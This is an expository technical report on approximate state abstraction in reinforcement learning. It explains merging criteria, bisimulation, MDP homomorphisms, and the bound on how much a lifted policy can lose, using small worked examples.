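# Approximate state abstractions in deep reinforcement learning and how far from optimal their policies can be

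## Merging states in a decision problem: the background

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The agent may be a program playing a video game, a robot arm, or an elevator controller. Most interesting tasks involve more situations than the agent can ever visit, and a common remedy is to treat many different situations as one, which is called state abstraction. A self-driving car can simplify its problem by ignoring the colour of buildings and lose nothing, but ignoring the colour of traffic lights would be dangerous. Other situations differ a little, in ways that matter a little, and a body of theory bounds how much reward an agent can lose by merging them.

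### The decision problem

Researchers usually state the problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step, the agent is in some state, chooses an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a next state, possibly at random. "Markov" means that the reward and the chances of each next state depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

An MDP has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward $R(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, a probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of then landing in $s'$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The discount factor reduces the weight of a reward with each further step into the future, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of its full value. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2016) scales all rewards to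 lie between 0 and 1, and this report follows the same convention. The most discounted reward an agent can collect is then $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$. A loss of 0.5 would be 5% of that maximum, and a loss of 9 would be 90%.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action in every state, perhaps at random. Its value $V^\pi(s)$ is the discounted reward that an agent can expect if it starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$ for ever. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity for an agent that takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ from then on:

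$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s').$$

The optimal value $V^*(s)$ is the highest value that any policy obtains from $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking $a$ in $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, a single deterministic policy attains $V^*$ in every state, a standard fact that Zurek and Chen (2026) recall in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*. In each state, this policy takes an action with the largest $Q^*(s,a)$, so $V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a)$. Knowing $Q^*$ is therefore enough to act optimally.

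### Why anyone merges states

That table quickly becomes too large, because it has one entry for every pair of state and action, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of things that can vary. Abel and colleagues mention a robot that has to arrange objects. If each object can lie in 100 places, five objects have ten billion possible arrangements, and even an algorithm whose running time is proportional to the number of states is too slow to be practical.

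Data run out as well. Zurek and Chen consider a learner that knows the rewards, does not know the transition probabilities, and can draw sample transitions from any state and action it likes. To find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal in every state it needs on the order of

$$\frac{|S|\,|A|}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, times a logarithmic factor. They also prove a lower bound of the same order for learners that fix in advance how many samples to draw from each pair. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the multiplier on $|S|\,|A|$ is 4,000, before constants and the logarithm. Merging a million states into a thousand would cut the requirement at least a thousandfold, provided the merging did no harm. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, use the term "sample-starved" for the regime in which the complexity of the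 environment so far exceeds the available data that nobody can estimate its rewards and transitions accurately.

Most of what an agent observes is often irrelevant to its task. A frame from an Atari game has 33,600 pixels, but *DeepMDP* (Gelada, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) points out that the positions and velocities of three objects are enough to play Pong. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) lists the colour of buildings and the type of roadside trees as details that a car's camera detects in a city but a driver can ignore. An agent that does not know it can ignore the trees must learn to stop at red lights separately for each type of tree.

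States can sometimes be merged without making the best policy any worse. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an agent walking down a wide, empty hallway to an exit at the far end. If the hallway is $N$ squares wide and $M$ long, the ground problem (the original MDP, with all its states kept apart) has $N \times M$ states. The agent's sideways position affects neither the best action nor its value, so $M$ states suffice. But a policy that cannot tell two states apart must act the same way in both, so if they have different best actions, more training cannot make it optimal. Merging states that share a best action can also cause problems. This is one of five merging criteria that Walsh, Li and Littman list in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, and the smaller problem it produces can have a solution that is suboptimal in the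 original.

### The abstract problem and the lifted policy

An abstraction is a function $\phi$ from ground states to abstract states. Two ground states are merged when $\phi$ sends them to the same place. To get a smaller MDP out of this, one has to decide what reward and what transitions an abstract state should have when its members disagree. The usual answer is to average. Give each ground state a weight $w(s)$ between 0 and 1, such that the weights within each merged group add up to 1, and set

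$$\bar R(\bar s,a) = \sum_{s:\,\phi(s)=\bar s} w(s)\,R(s,a), \qquad \bar P(\bar s'\mid \bar s,a) = \sum_{s:\,\phi(s)=\bar s} w(s)\sum_{s':\,\phi(s')=\bar s'}P(s'\mid s,a).$$

The result is the abstract problem. Abel and colleagues put no further condition on the weights. Equal weights are the simplest choice, but *Scaling Marginalized Importance Sampling to High-Dimensional State-Spaces via State Abstraction* (2022) weights each state by its share of a given policy's visits to the group.

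The abstract problem is a valid MDP, but in general it does not accurately describe anything. Suppose two states form a group, and a certain action leads from the first to the goal and from the second back to the start. With equal weights, the action has a 50% chance of each outcome in the abstract problem. In the ground problem, the outcome depends entirely on which of the two states the agent is in, and the abstraction discards that information. Abel regards such models as bound to be wrong but possibly useful.

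Solving the abstract problem yields an optimal abstract policy $\bar\pi^*$, which picks an action for each abstract state. The lifted policy $\pi_\phi(s) = \bar\pi^*(\phi(s))$ applies it to the ground problem by taking, in each ground state $s$, the action chosen for the abstract state $\phi(s)$. The agent then earns the ground problem's rewards, which may differ from those the abstract problem predicts.

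So there are two ways for an abstraction to go wrong, and the literature bounds both. The suboptimality of the lifted policy in state $s$ is

$$V^*(s) - V^{\pi_\phi}(s),$$

the best value obtainable from $s$ minus the value the lifted policy in fact obtains. The value error is the gap between a value predicted in the abstract problem, such as $\bar V^*(\phi(s))$, and a true value in the ground problem. The first is a loss of reward and the second a mistake in prediction. Chen and colleagues keep the same two targets apart when they count samples, as do Gelada and colleagues, who bound each separately.

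A policy can be optimal even when the value error is large. If the abstract problem overestimates every action value by exactly 3, the value error is 3 everywhere, but the ranking of the actions is unchanged and the suboptimality is zero. A small value error does limit the suboptimality, because an agent that predicts every $Q^*(s,a)$ almost correctly can only confuse actions that are almost equally good. However, the agent may repeat the same small mistake at every step, so the losses can add up.

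### A two-state example

The smallest problem that shows this has two states, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two actions, $a$ and $b$, neither of which changes the state. The discount factor is 0.9. In $x_1$, action $a$ gives a reward of 1 and $b$ gives $1-\delta$; in $x_2$, these rewards are swapped. Here are the rewards for $\delta = 0.05$, with a last row for the abstract state formed by merging $x_1$ and $x_2$ with equal weights.

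| State | Reward for $a$ | Reward for $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 0.95 |
| $x_2$ | 0.95 | 1 |
| merged | 0.975 | 0.975 |

An agent that can tell the states apart takes $a$ in $x_1$ and $b$ in $x_2$, collects a reward of 1 at every step, and obtains the maximum value of 10 from either state. The two states have very similar optimal action values. Action $a$ is worth 10 in $x_1$ and 9.95 in $x_2$, and $b$ is worth 9.95 in $x_1$ and 10 in $x_2$, so the values of each action differ by half a per cent between the states.

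In the merged problem the two actions tie, and the optimal abstract value is $0.975/(1-0.9) = 9.75$. Suppose the tie goes to $a$, so the lifted policy takes $a$ everywhere. (A slightly larger weight on $x_1$ would make $a$ strictly better, so the example doesn't depend on the tie-breaking rule.) From $x_1$ the policy's value is still 10. From $x_2$ it earns 0.95 at every step, for a value of $0.95/(1-0.9) = 9.5$, which is 0.5 below optimal. In general the loss is $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, because the agent gives up $\delta$ at every step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted total is ten times the loss from a single mistake.

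The value error is smaller than that. The abstract prediction of 9.75 differs by 0.25 from both the optimal value of 10 and what the lifted policy earns, which is 9.5 from $x_2$ and 10 from the other state. Anyone who checked only the predictions might miss that the agent loses 0.5 from $x_2$, twice the prediction error.

Choosing actions at random can reduce the worst loss but not the average loss. Tossing a fair coin between $a$ and $b$ at each step earns an average reward of 0.975 per step and has a value of 9.75 from both states, so the worst loss falls to 0.25. Averaged over the two states, the loss is 0.25 under either policy, and under any other policy that sees only the merged state and keeps no memory. An agent with a memory could identify its state from the first reward it received, but then it would no longer be using the abstraction. The loss comes from the missing information,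 so better learning or planning on the abstract problem cannot remove it.

### Neural encoders, and how to measure distance

A deep reinforcement learning agent uses neural networks where a classical agent uses a table. An encoder turns an observation, typically a few screen images, into a vector of perhaps a few dozen or a few hundred numbers. The space of these vectors is the latent space. A critic network estimates action values from the vector, and an actor network chooses the action, though some agents have no actor and take the action the critic rates highest. The agent stores its past transitions (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay buffer and trains on random batches of them. Roh, Bae and Choi (2026), in *PAMD*, work with agents of this kind and replace the background of a simulated running task with unrelated video to test whether the encoder has learned to ignore what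 is irrelevant. Some agents train the encoder directly on the critic's errors, whereas in the agent of *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the value and policy networks are trained separately from the encoder and take its output as given.

The encoder does the job of $\phi$, but it usually merges two images by mapping them to nearby vectors rather than to exactly the same one. The networks downstream tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so the agent treats the two images in nearly the same way. A theory of this approximate merging needs a distance between states and a distance between probability distributions over next states.

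For the distributions, the usual choice is the Wasserstein distance. Think of two piles of sand at spots 2 metres apart. In the first arrangement, 70 per cent of the sand lies on the left and 30 per cent on the right. In the second, 40 per cent lies on the left and 60 on the right. To turn the first into the second, the cheapest plan is to carry 30 per cent of the sand from left to right, over 2 metres, at a cost of $0.3 \times 2 = 0.6$. A wasteful plan might carry 60 per cent to the right and 30 per cent back, at a cost of 1.8. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan. For two distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$ over points with a distance $d$ between them,

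$$W_d(\mu,\nu) = \min_{\lambda}\sum_{x,y} d(x,y)\,\lambda(x,y),$$

where $\lambda(x,y)$ is the amount of mass that the plan moves from $x$ to $y$, and the minimum runs over all plans that start from $\mu$ and end at $\nu$.

The Wasserstein distance is suitable because it takes account of how far apart the points are. If the two spots are moved to within 1 centimetre of each other, the distance drops to 0.003, although the percentages on the left and right differ as much as before. Similarly, if an action leads from one state to $y_1$ and from another to $y_2$, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are practically the same situation, the Wasserstein distance between the outcomes is close to zero. If we compared only the probabilities, the outcomes would appear to have nothing in common.

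A function $f$ is Lipschitz, with constant $K$, if $|f(x)-f(y)| \le K\,d(x,y)$ for every pair of points. The constant limits how steep the function can be. Along a road whose gradient never exceeds 10 per cent, altitude is a Lipschitz function of distance travelled with $K = 0.1$, so two points 100 metres apart differ in height by at most 10 metres. If an agent's value function is Lipschitz in the latent space, states with nearby vectors have similar values.

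Monge–Kantorovich duality, a theorem on which Gelada and colleagues rely, connects the two notions. It states that the Wasserstein distance between $\mu$ and $\nu$ equals the largest difference between a function's averages under the two distributions, taken over all functions with Lipschitz constant 1. In the sand example, the function that is 2 on the left and 0 on the right averages 1.4 in the first arrangement and 0.8 in the second, and the difference of 0.6 equals the Wasserstein distance. It follows that if $V$ is Lipschitz with constant $K$, the expected value of the next state differs between two distributions by at most $K$ times their Wasserstein distance. This bounds how much the second term in the equation for $Q^\pi$ above, which concerns the future, can differ between them.

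The condition on $V$ does not hold automatically, since a value function may have no useful Lipschitz constant. Gelada and colleagues guarantee it by assuming that one step of the latent model always multiplies the distance between two states by less than $1/\gamma$, so discounting shrinks future differences faster than the distance can grow. The two-state example satisfies this assumption. Each action leaves the agent where it is, so the next-state distributions are single points and the Wasserstein distance between them is still $d(x_1,x_2)$.

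## Which differences between states can be ignored

An agent can ignore some differences between states, however large, without performing any worse. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, reduced earlier researchers' merging rules to five exact criteria, each of which requires the states in a group to be identical in some respect. The table lists them from finest to coarsest. A finer criterion permits fewer mergers, and any abstraction that satisfies it also satisfies the coarser ones below it. The last two columns give results that Walsh and colleagues restate from Li, Walsh and Littman.

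| Criterion | What merged states must share | Does planning find an optimal policy? | Does Q-learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | Reward for every action, and the chance of reaching each group | Yes | Yes |
| Same Q under every policy | $Q^\pi(s,a)$ for every action and every policy | Yes | Yes |
| Same optimal Q | $Q^*(s,a)$ for every action | Yes | Yes |
| Same best action and its value | The best action, and $V^*(s)$ | Yes | Yes, though its estimates may not settle |
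| Same best action only | The best action | Not always | Not always |

A planner knows the averaged rewards and transitions and solves the abstract problem directly. Q-learning works from experience. After each step, the agent moves its estimate for the action it took towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. With an abstraction, it keeps one estimate per abstract state and action:

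$$Q(\phi(s),a)\;\xleftarrow{\;\alpha\;}\;r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(\phi(s'),a'),$$

where $\alpha$ is the fraction of the gap that each update closes. Under the fourth criterion, these estimates may never converge unless the agent chooses its actions by a fixed rule while it learns. The action they rank highest is optimal either way.

One pair of states, $s$ and $t$, is enough to show how the criteria differ, with $\gamma = 0.9$. In $s$, the only action pays 0.9 and ends the episode. In $t$, the same action pays nothing and leads to a state $u$, where it pays 1 and ends the episode. The models of $s$ and $t$ differ, but both states are worth 0.9 under the only possible policy. If there is a second action, which pays 0 in $u$ and does the same as the first in $s$ and $t$, a policy that takes it in $u$ reduces the value of $t$ to 0 and leaves $s$ at 0.9. The two states' values then no longer agree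 under every policy, but their optimal Q-values do. If the second action instead ends the episode with a reward of 0.5 in $s$ and 0.2 in $t$, the optimal Q-values differ too, but the best action and its value are the same. If the first action's reward in $s$ also rises from 0.9 to 1, only the best action is the same.

The ordering in the table holds if "every policy" means every policy that acts the same way in merged states. Without that restriction, two exact copies of a state can have different action values even though they have the same model. Suppose that in both copies $a$ pays 1, $b$ pays 0 and neither action moves the agent. Under a policy that takes $a$ in one copy and $b$ in the other, action $a$ is worth 10 in the first and 1 in the second.

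Merging on equal optimal Q-values is safe for a simple reason. Let $q(\bar s,a)$ be the value that all members of the group $\bar s$ share. Then $\max_{a'}q(\phi(s'),a')$ equals $V^*(s')$ for every next state $s'$, and the abstract problem's equation for the value of $a$ becomes

$$\sum_{s:\,\phi(s)=\bar s}w(s)\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V^*(s')\Big]=\sum_{s:\,\phi(s)=\bar s}w(s)\,Q^*(s,a)=q(\bar s,a).$$

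The true values therefore solve the abstract problem, whatever the weights. If the states in a group share only the best action and its value, the averages for the other actions combine different values, but these are all below $V^*$, so the best action still has the highest average. If $V^*$ varies within a group, the first step fails, because the value of arriving in the group depends on which state is reached.

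### When matching the best action is not enough

The coarsest criterion matches intuition. In the Taxi task, a standard test problem with 500 states, a taxi collects a passenger and drives to one of four places. The passenger's destination doesn't affect the best action until the passenger is in the car. Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, developed statistical tests to detect such irrelevance, and gave a small problem in which ignoring the irrelevant information goes wrong.

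The problem has two starting states, which behave alike, and two final states, one good and one poor. Jong and Stone draw its two actions as solid and dashed arrows. From either starting state, solid gives a reward of 0 and leads to the good state, and dashed gives a reward of 1 and leads to the poor state. In the good state, both actions give 3. In the poor state, solid gives 0 and dashed gives 1. (Dividing every reward by 3 would put them between 0 and 1 without changing any decision.) Solid followed by dashed is optimal, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ it is worth $0 + 0.9\times 3 = 2.7$.

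Dashed is a best action in both final states, so the coarsest criterion allows an abstraction to merge them. With equal weights, dashed then has a reward of 2 in the merged final state. From the start, solid seems to be worth $0 + 0.9\times 2 = 1.8$ and dashed $1 + 0.9\times 2 = 2.8$. The planner picks dashed, and the lifted policy has a return of $1 + 0.9\times 1 = 1.9$ instead of 2.7. Other weights don't help, because both actions now lead to the same merged state and dashed has the higher immediate reward. An optimal policy still exists on the merged states, and in that sense Abel lists the loss of this criterion as zero, but a planner or a Q-learner that uses the merged values will not find it.

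Jong and Stone address this by confining the merging to an optional routine, during which the agent ignores the irrelevant variables. The agent also keeps its ordinary actions and learns to avoid the routine wherever the merging hurts performance.

A coarser criterion can shrink a problem much further. Walsh and colleagues built a grid world with two extra variables, a colour and a counter, each with $d$ possible values, so the number of states grows as $d^2$. One action changes only the counter, with a penalty of 1, and another changes the colour, with a penalty that rises with the colour's current value. Merging states on optimal Q-values discards the counter but keeps the colour, because the colour affects the value of an action, even though the agent should never take it. The number of states then grows as $d$. Merging on the best action and its value discards both variables, so the number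 of states does not depend on $d$. The coarsest criterion also discards one of the two grid coordinates, and planning then produces a suboptimal policy.

The Q-value criteria require knowing $Q^*$, which normally means having already solved the problem. Walsh and colleagues justify this work by reusing its results. They solve a few source problems, find which variables are irrelevant there, and ignore those variables in new problems of the same family. Which differences can be ignored also depends on the purpose of the abstraction. *Forward and Backward State Abstractions for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) introduces further irrelevance conditions for using data collected by one policy to estimate how well another would do.

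### Splitting until nothing changes

The same-model criterion can be applied without first solving the problem. Its definition looks circular because two states belong in the same group if they have the same chances of reaching each group. An equivalence of this kind is called a bisimulation. *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) computes the coarsest one by starting with too few groups and splitting them. Dean and Givan extended this method with Greig in a 2003 paper.

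1. Put all states with the same reward for every action into one block.
2. Look for a block $B$, an action and a block $C$ such that the states in $B$ have different chances of landing in $C$. Split $B$ according to those chances.
3. Repeat until no such block is left.

Every split adds a block, and there cannot be more blocks than states, so the procedure ends. It separates two states only when any valid grouping would have to separate them, so the result has as few blocks as possible.

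*Transfer with Model Features in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses a grid with three columns, in which the agent can move up, down, left or right. Every action taken in one column gives a reward of 1, and all others give 0. If the rewarding column is on the right and the grid has two rows, there are six states. Grouping them by reward separates the two right-hand cells from the other four. Moving right always reaches the rewarding column from the two middle cells but never from the two left-hand cells, so the group of four splits in two. No further split is needed, because up and down keep the agent in its column, and left and right have the same effect in both rows. This leaves three states, one per column, with optimal values of 10, 9 and 8.1 from right to left when $\gamma = 0.9$. A grid with a hundred rows would also reduce to three states.

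In the Upworld grid of Abel and colleagues, $N$ rows high and $M$ columns wide, the agent can move left, right or up, and it earns a reward for every move that ends in the top row. With a reward of 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, moving up is worth 10 from the row just below the top, 9 from the next row down and 8.1 from the row below that, whatever the column. All cells in a row have the same optimal Q-values, so merging them reduces $N \times M$ states to $N$ without making the resulting policy any worse. In their experiments, this reduces 40 states to 10.

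The same-model criterion also merges Upworld's rows, so the grid shows how much merging can reduce the number of states, but not any advantage of one criterion over the other. The best-action criterion merges all 40 cells into one state, because up is optimal everywhere. With equal weights, the planner still chooses up, which earns a reward in 8 of the 40 cells, while a sideways move earns one in 4. The criterion does not guarantee this choice, though, as the solid and dashed arrows showed.

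### The same move under another name

All five criteria compare action $a$ in one state with the same action in another, so they do not account for mirror symmetry between states. Suppose a two-by-two grid has the goal in the north-east corner, square $A$ in the north-west and square $B$ in the south-east. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. $A$ and $B$ are both one step from the goal and equivalent by symmetry, but the agent must go east from $A$ and north from $B$. Going east has value 1 in $A$ and 0.9 in $B$, where the agent hits the wall and reaches the goal a step later. Even the coarsest criterion keeps the two states apart because their best actions differ.

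Ravindran and Barto, in *Approximate Homomorphisms*, deal with this by letting the abstraction rename actions, in a different way for each state. An MDP homomorphism consists of the function $\phi$ on states and, for each state $s$, a function $g_s$ that gives every action its name in the abstract problem. For all states, actions and groups it must satisfy

$$R'(\phi(s),g_s(a))=R(s,a),\qquad P'(\bar s'\mid\phi(s),g_s(a))=\sum_{s'':\,\phi(s'')=\bar s'}P(s''\mid s,a).$$

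If $g_s$ leaves all action names unchanged, these conditions are the same-model criterion. In the small grid, $g_A$ keeps the action names, while $g_B$ swaps north with east and south with west. After this renaming, the Q-values of $A$ and $B$ match for each action, and the two states merge. On a 10-by-10 grid with the same diagonal symmetry, merging reduces 100 squares to 55.

Ravindran and Barto showed earlier that lifting an optimal policy of the reduced problem back to the original problem gives an optimal policy there. Lifting includes translating the action names, so where the abstract policy goes "east", the agent goes east in $A$ and north in $B$. If several ground actions share one abstract name, the agent picks among them at random.

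In the two-state example, none of the five criteria merges $x_1$ and $x_2$, because their rewards, optimal Q-values and best actions all differ. Yet swapping the names of $a$ and $b$ in $x_2$ makes the states identical, so a homomorphism can reduce the problem without loss to a single state where one action gives a reward of 1 and the other 0.95. As shown earlier, every memoryless policy that depends only on the merged state loses 0.25 on average. The homomorphism avoids this loss because the agent uses its knowledge of whether it is in $x_1$ or $x_2$ to translate the abstract action into $a$ or $b$. A homomorphism therefore makes the problem smaller to solve, but the agent must still observe the full state when it acts.

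The requirement that every reward and transition match is stronger than necessary. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) drops the assumption that the reduced problem is itself an MDP, which can make it much smaller. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes*, keep an abstract process but ask instead that averages agree. They fix a ground policy $\pi$, which turns the MDP into a Markov chain, a process with no choices left in it. Each abstract state $u$ stands for a probability distribution over ground states, and these distributions form the rows of a matrix $P_\nu$. The abstract chain, with transitions $P_U$ and rewards $R_U$, must satisfy

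$$P_U P_\nu = P_\nu P^\pi, \qquad R_U = P_\nu R^\pi.$$

In other words, spreading out from $u$ over its ground states and then taking a ground step must give the same distribution as taking an abstract step and then spreading out. Applying this repeatedly shows that the value of $u$ is the average of the ground values, $V_U = P_\nu V^\pi$. If one mapping from ground policies to abstract policies achieves this for every ground policy, then a ground policy is optimal exactly when its abstract counterpart is. Zhao and colleagues describe this condition as strictly weaker than an MDP homomorphism, but some homomorphisms violate it. Suppose two states are exact copies, and from either, action $a$ leads to the first and action $b$ to the second. A homomorphism merges them, but no single distribution over the pair stays the same under both the policy that always takes $a$ and the one that always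 takes $b$. Where the condition fails, Zhao and colleagues use a least-squares fit and bound the resulting error. In experiments on tasks including a four-room maze and queueing networks, they report that their method trains faster than classical aggregation and produces policies of competitive quality.

In the two-state example, the theorem's transition condition holds for every policy, even with $x_1$ and $x_2$ merged, because no action moves the agent. The abstract reward is the average of what the ground policy earns in the two states, so it reaches 1 only when that policy takes $a$ in $x_1$ and $b$ in $x_2$. The abstract values rank the ground policies correctly, but an agent that sees only the merged state cannot follow the policy worth 10.

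### How a tiny change undoes the merging

With exact criteria, a tiny change in one reward can undo an entire abstraction. Suppose the three-column grid has a hundred rows, and the reward in the top right-hand cell drops from 1 to 0.999. The splitting procedure now separates that cell from the rest of its column. The cell below splits off next, because it can reach the top cell in one step up, and the rest of the column follows one cell at a time. The middle column then splits, because moving right from each of its cells now leads to a different block, and the left-hand column splits for the same reason. The abstraction had reduced 300 states to 3, but now it has 300 again.

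Merging on optimal Q-values is affected less by the odd cell. An agent that starts in the third row or below never has a reason to visit that cell, and a single action cannot take it there. So in each column only the top two rows separate from the others, and 9 abstract states remain. This robustness depends on the problem. Abel and colleagues generated a random MDP with 100 states and three actions, in which each action leads to one of two randomly chosen states. No two states had identical optimal Q-values, so exact merging combined none of them.

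The obvious repair is a tolerance. Dean, Givan and Leach (1997), in *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes*, already grouped states that behave approximately alike, and called such groupings $\varepsilon$-homogeneous. Abel and colleagues define an approximate version of the optimal-Q criterion, in which two states may share a group only if

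$$|Q^*(s_1,a)-Q^*(s_2,a)|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every action } a,$$

and one of the same-model criterion, which requires, for every action $a$ and every abstract state $\bar s'$,

$$|R(s_1,a)-R(s_2,a)|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad\Big|\sum_{s':\,\phi(s')=\bar s'}\big[P(s'\mid s_1,a)-P(s'\mid s_2,a)\big]\Big|\le\varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0$ these are the exact criteria. In the altered grid, a tolerance of 0.002 on the Q-values, or of 0.001 on rewards and transitions, is enough to restore the three columns. Homomorphisms can be relaxed in a similar way, by averaging. If moving east from $A$ succeeds 90% of the time and moving north from $B$ succeeds 80% of the time, Ravindran and Barto would still merge the two, and with equal weights the merged action succeeds 85% of the time.

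The tolerance on transitions applies to each group separately, so small differences can add up to a large one across many groups. Suppose an action leads from $s_1$ to each of a hundred groups with probability 0.01, and from $s_2$ to each of a hundred different groups with probability 0.01. The two states have no outcome in common, but no single probability differs by more than 0.01, so the criterion with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ lets an abstraction merge them. This is why the loss bound for this criterion grows with the number of states.

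Using a tolerance also means there is no longer a unique coarsest grouping, because closeness is not transitive. If a state's Q-values are within $\varepsilon$ of a second state's, and the second's are within $\varepsilon$ of a third's, the first and third can be $2\varepsilon$ apart. Abel and colleagues build their groups greedily, and since the result depends on the order in which they consider the states, they randomise that order across trials. Abel recounts that Even-Dar and Mansour proved that finding the grouping with the fewest states is NP-hard. Abel also defines an abstraction that restores transitivity by sorting every $Q^*(s,a)$ into intervals of width $d$ and merging states whose values fall into the same interval for every action. However, two states with almost equal values can fall on opposite sides of a boundary and so stay separate.

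In the two-state example, both approximate criteria allow $x_1$ and $x_2$ to be merged once $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.05. The Q-values of the two states differ by 0.05 for each action, and so do the rewards. The transitions do not differ once the states are merged, because both then lead back to the merged state with certainty. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the lifted policy can lose 0.5, ten times the tolerance, when it starts from one of the two states.

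## How much a policy can lose when similar states are merged

Abel and colleagues proved a limit on the loss from merging similar states that holds in every MDP. If the optimal Q-values of merged states are within $\varepsilon$ of each other for every action, then in every ground state $s$

$$V^*(s)-V^{\pi_\phi}(s)\;\le\;\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The limit does not depend on the number of states or on the weights used for averaging. Abel and colleagues note that Marcus Hutter had proved the same result differently.

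### From similar action values to a bounded loss

The proof starts by limiting the value error. The abstract problem predicts

$$\bar Q^*(\phi(s),a)=\sum_{g:\,\phi(g)=\phi(s)}w(g)\Big[R(g,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid g,a)\,\bar V^*(\phi(s'))\Big].$$

Let $D$ be the largest difference between $\bar Q^*(\phi(s),a)$ and $Q^*(s,a)$ over all states and actions. If the true value $V^*(s')$ stood in place of $\bar V^*(\phi(s'))$, the right-hand side would be a weighted average of $Q^*(g,a)$ over the group. Every member of the group is within $\varepsilon$ of $Q^*(s,a)$, so the average is too. Putting $\bar V^*$ back changes the result by at most $\gamma D$. This is because $V^*$ and $\bar V^*$ are each the largest of a list of action values, and if the entries of two lists differ by at most $D$, so do their maxima. Therefore $D\le\varepsilon+\gamma D$, which gives

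$$|Q^*(s,a)-\bar Q^*(\phi(s),a)|\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

Abel and colleagues prove the same inequality by induction. They consider a process that follows the abstract problem for $T$ steps and then switches to the ground problem. The error is at most $\varepsilon$ with one abstract step and $\varepsilon+\gamma\varepsilon$ with two, and this bound approaches $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ as $T$ grows.

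The next step limits the cost of a single choice. Let $a^*$ be the best action in $s$ and $\bar a$ the action that the abstract problem ranks highest. Then

$$Q^*(s,a^*)\;\le\;\bar Q^*(\phi(s),a^*)+\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\;\le\;\bar Q^*(\phi(s),\bar a)+\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\;\le\;Q^*(s,\bar a)+\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The middle inequality holds because $\bar a$ has the highest abstract value, and the other two apply the bound on the value error. An agent that takes $\bar a$ once and acts optimally afterwards therefore loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The factor of 2 is there because, in the worst case, the abstract value is too low for the best action and too high for $\bar a$, each by $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

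The lifted policy does not act optimally afterwards, because it goes on using the abstract problem's choices. Abel and colleagues consider an agent that follows the lifted policy for $t$ steps and then switches to the optimal policy. Each further step under the lifted policy adds a loss of at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, discounted by the time at which it occurs. As $t$ grows, the total approaches

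$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)=\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from planning, because errors in the predicted future feed into the predicted value of the present, and the other comes from acting, because the agent can make the same mistake at every step. Together with the factor of 2, they multiply the tolerance by 200 when $\gamma=0.9$ and by 20,000 when $\gamma=0.99$.

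The two-state example shows how much room each step of the proof leaves.

| Quantity, with $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\gamma=0.9$ | Limit in the proof | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| Largest value error for an action | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Cost of one wrong choice | 1 | 0.05 |
| Cost of choosing wrongly for ever | 10 | 0.5 |

The limit is twice the actual value in the first row but 20 times the actual value in the second and third, so most of the excess arises when the agent compares actions. In the abstract problem, both actions have a value of 9.75, while their true values in $x_2$ are 10 and 9.95. The abstract values are too low by 0.25 and 0.2, so most of the error cancels when the agent compares the actions. The limit is larger because the proof must also cover errors in opposite directions.

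The final limit of 10 is the most an agent can lose in any MDP with this discount factor, so the bound is vacuous here. Abel and colleagues point out that this happens whenever the bound reaches $1/(1-\gamma)$, that is, for any tolerance of at least $(1-\gamma)/2$. With $\gamma=0.99$, the threshold is 0.005, while action values can be as high as 100. For the bound to guarantee a loss of at most 5% of the maximum, $\varepsilon$ must be at most $0.025\,(1-\gamma)$, which is 0.0025 when $\gamma=0.9$.

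*Approximate State Abstraction for Markov Games* (Ishibashi, Abe and Iwasaki, 2025) extends the argument to two-player zero-sum games and proves that the two players could gain at most $12\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^3$ in total by switching to their best replies.

### Merging states whose actions have similar shares

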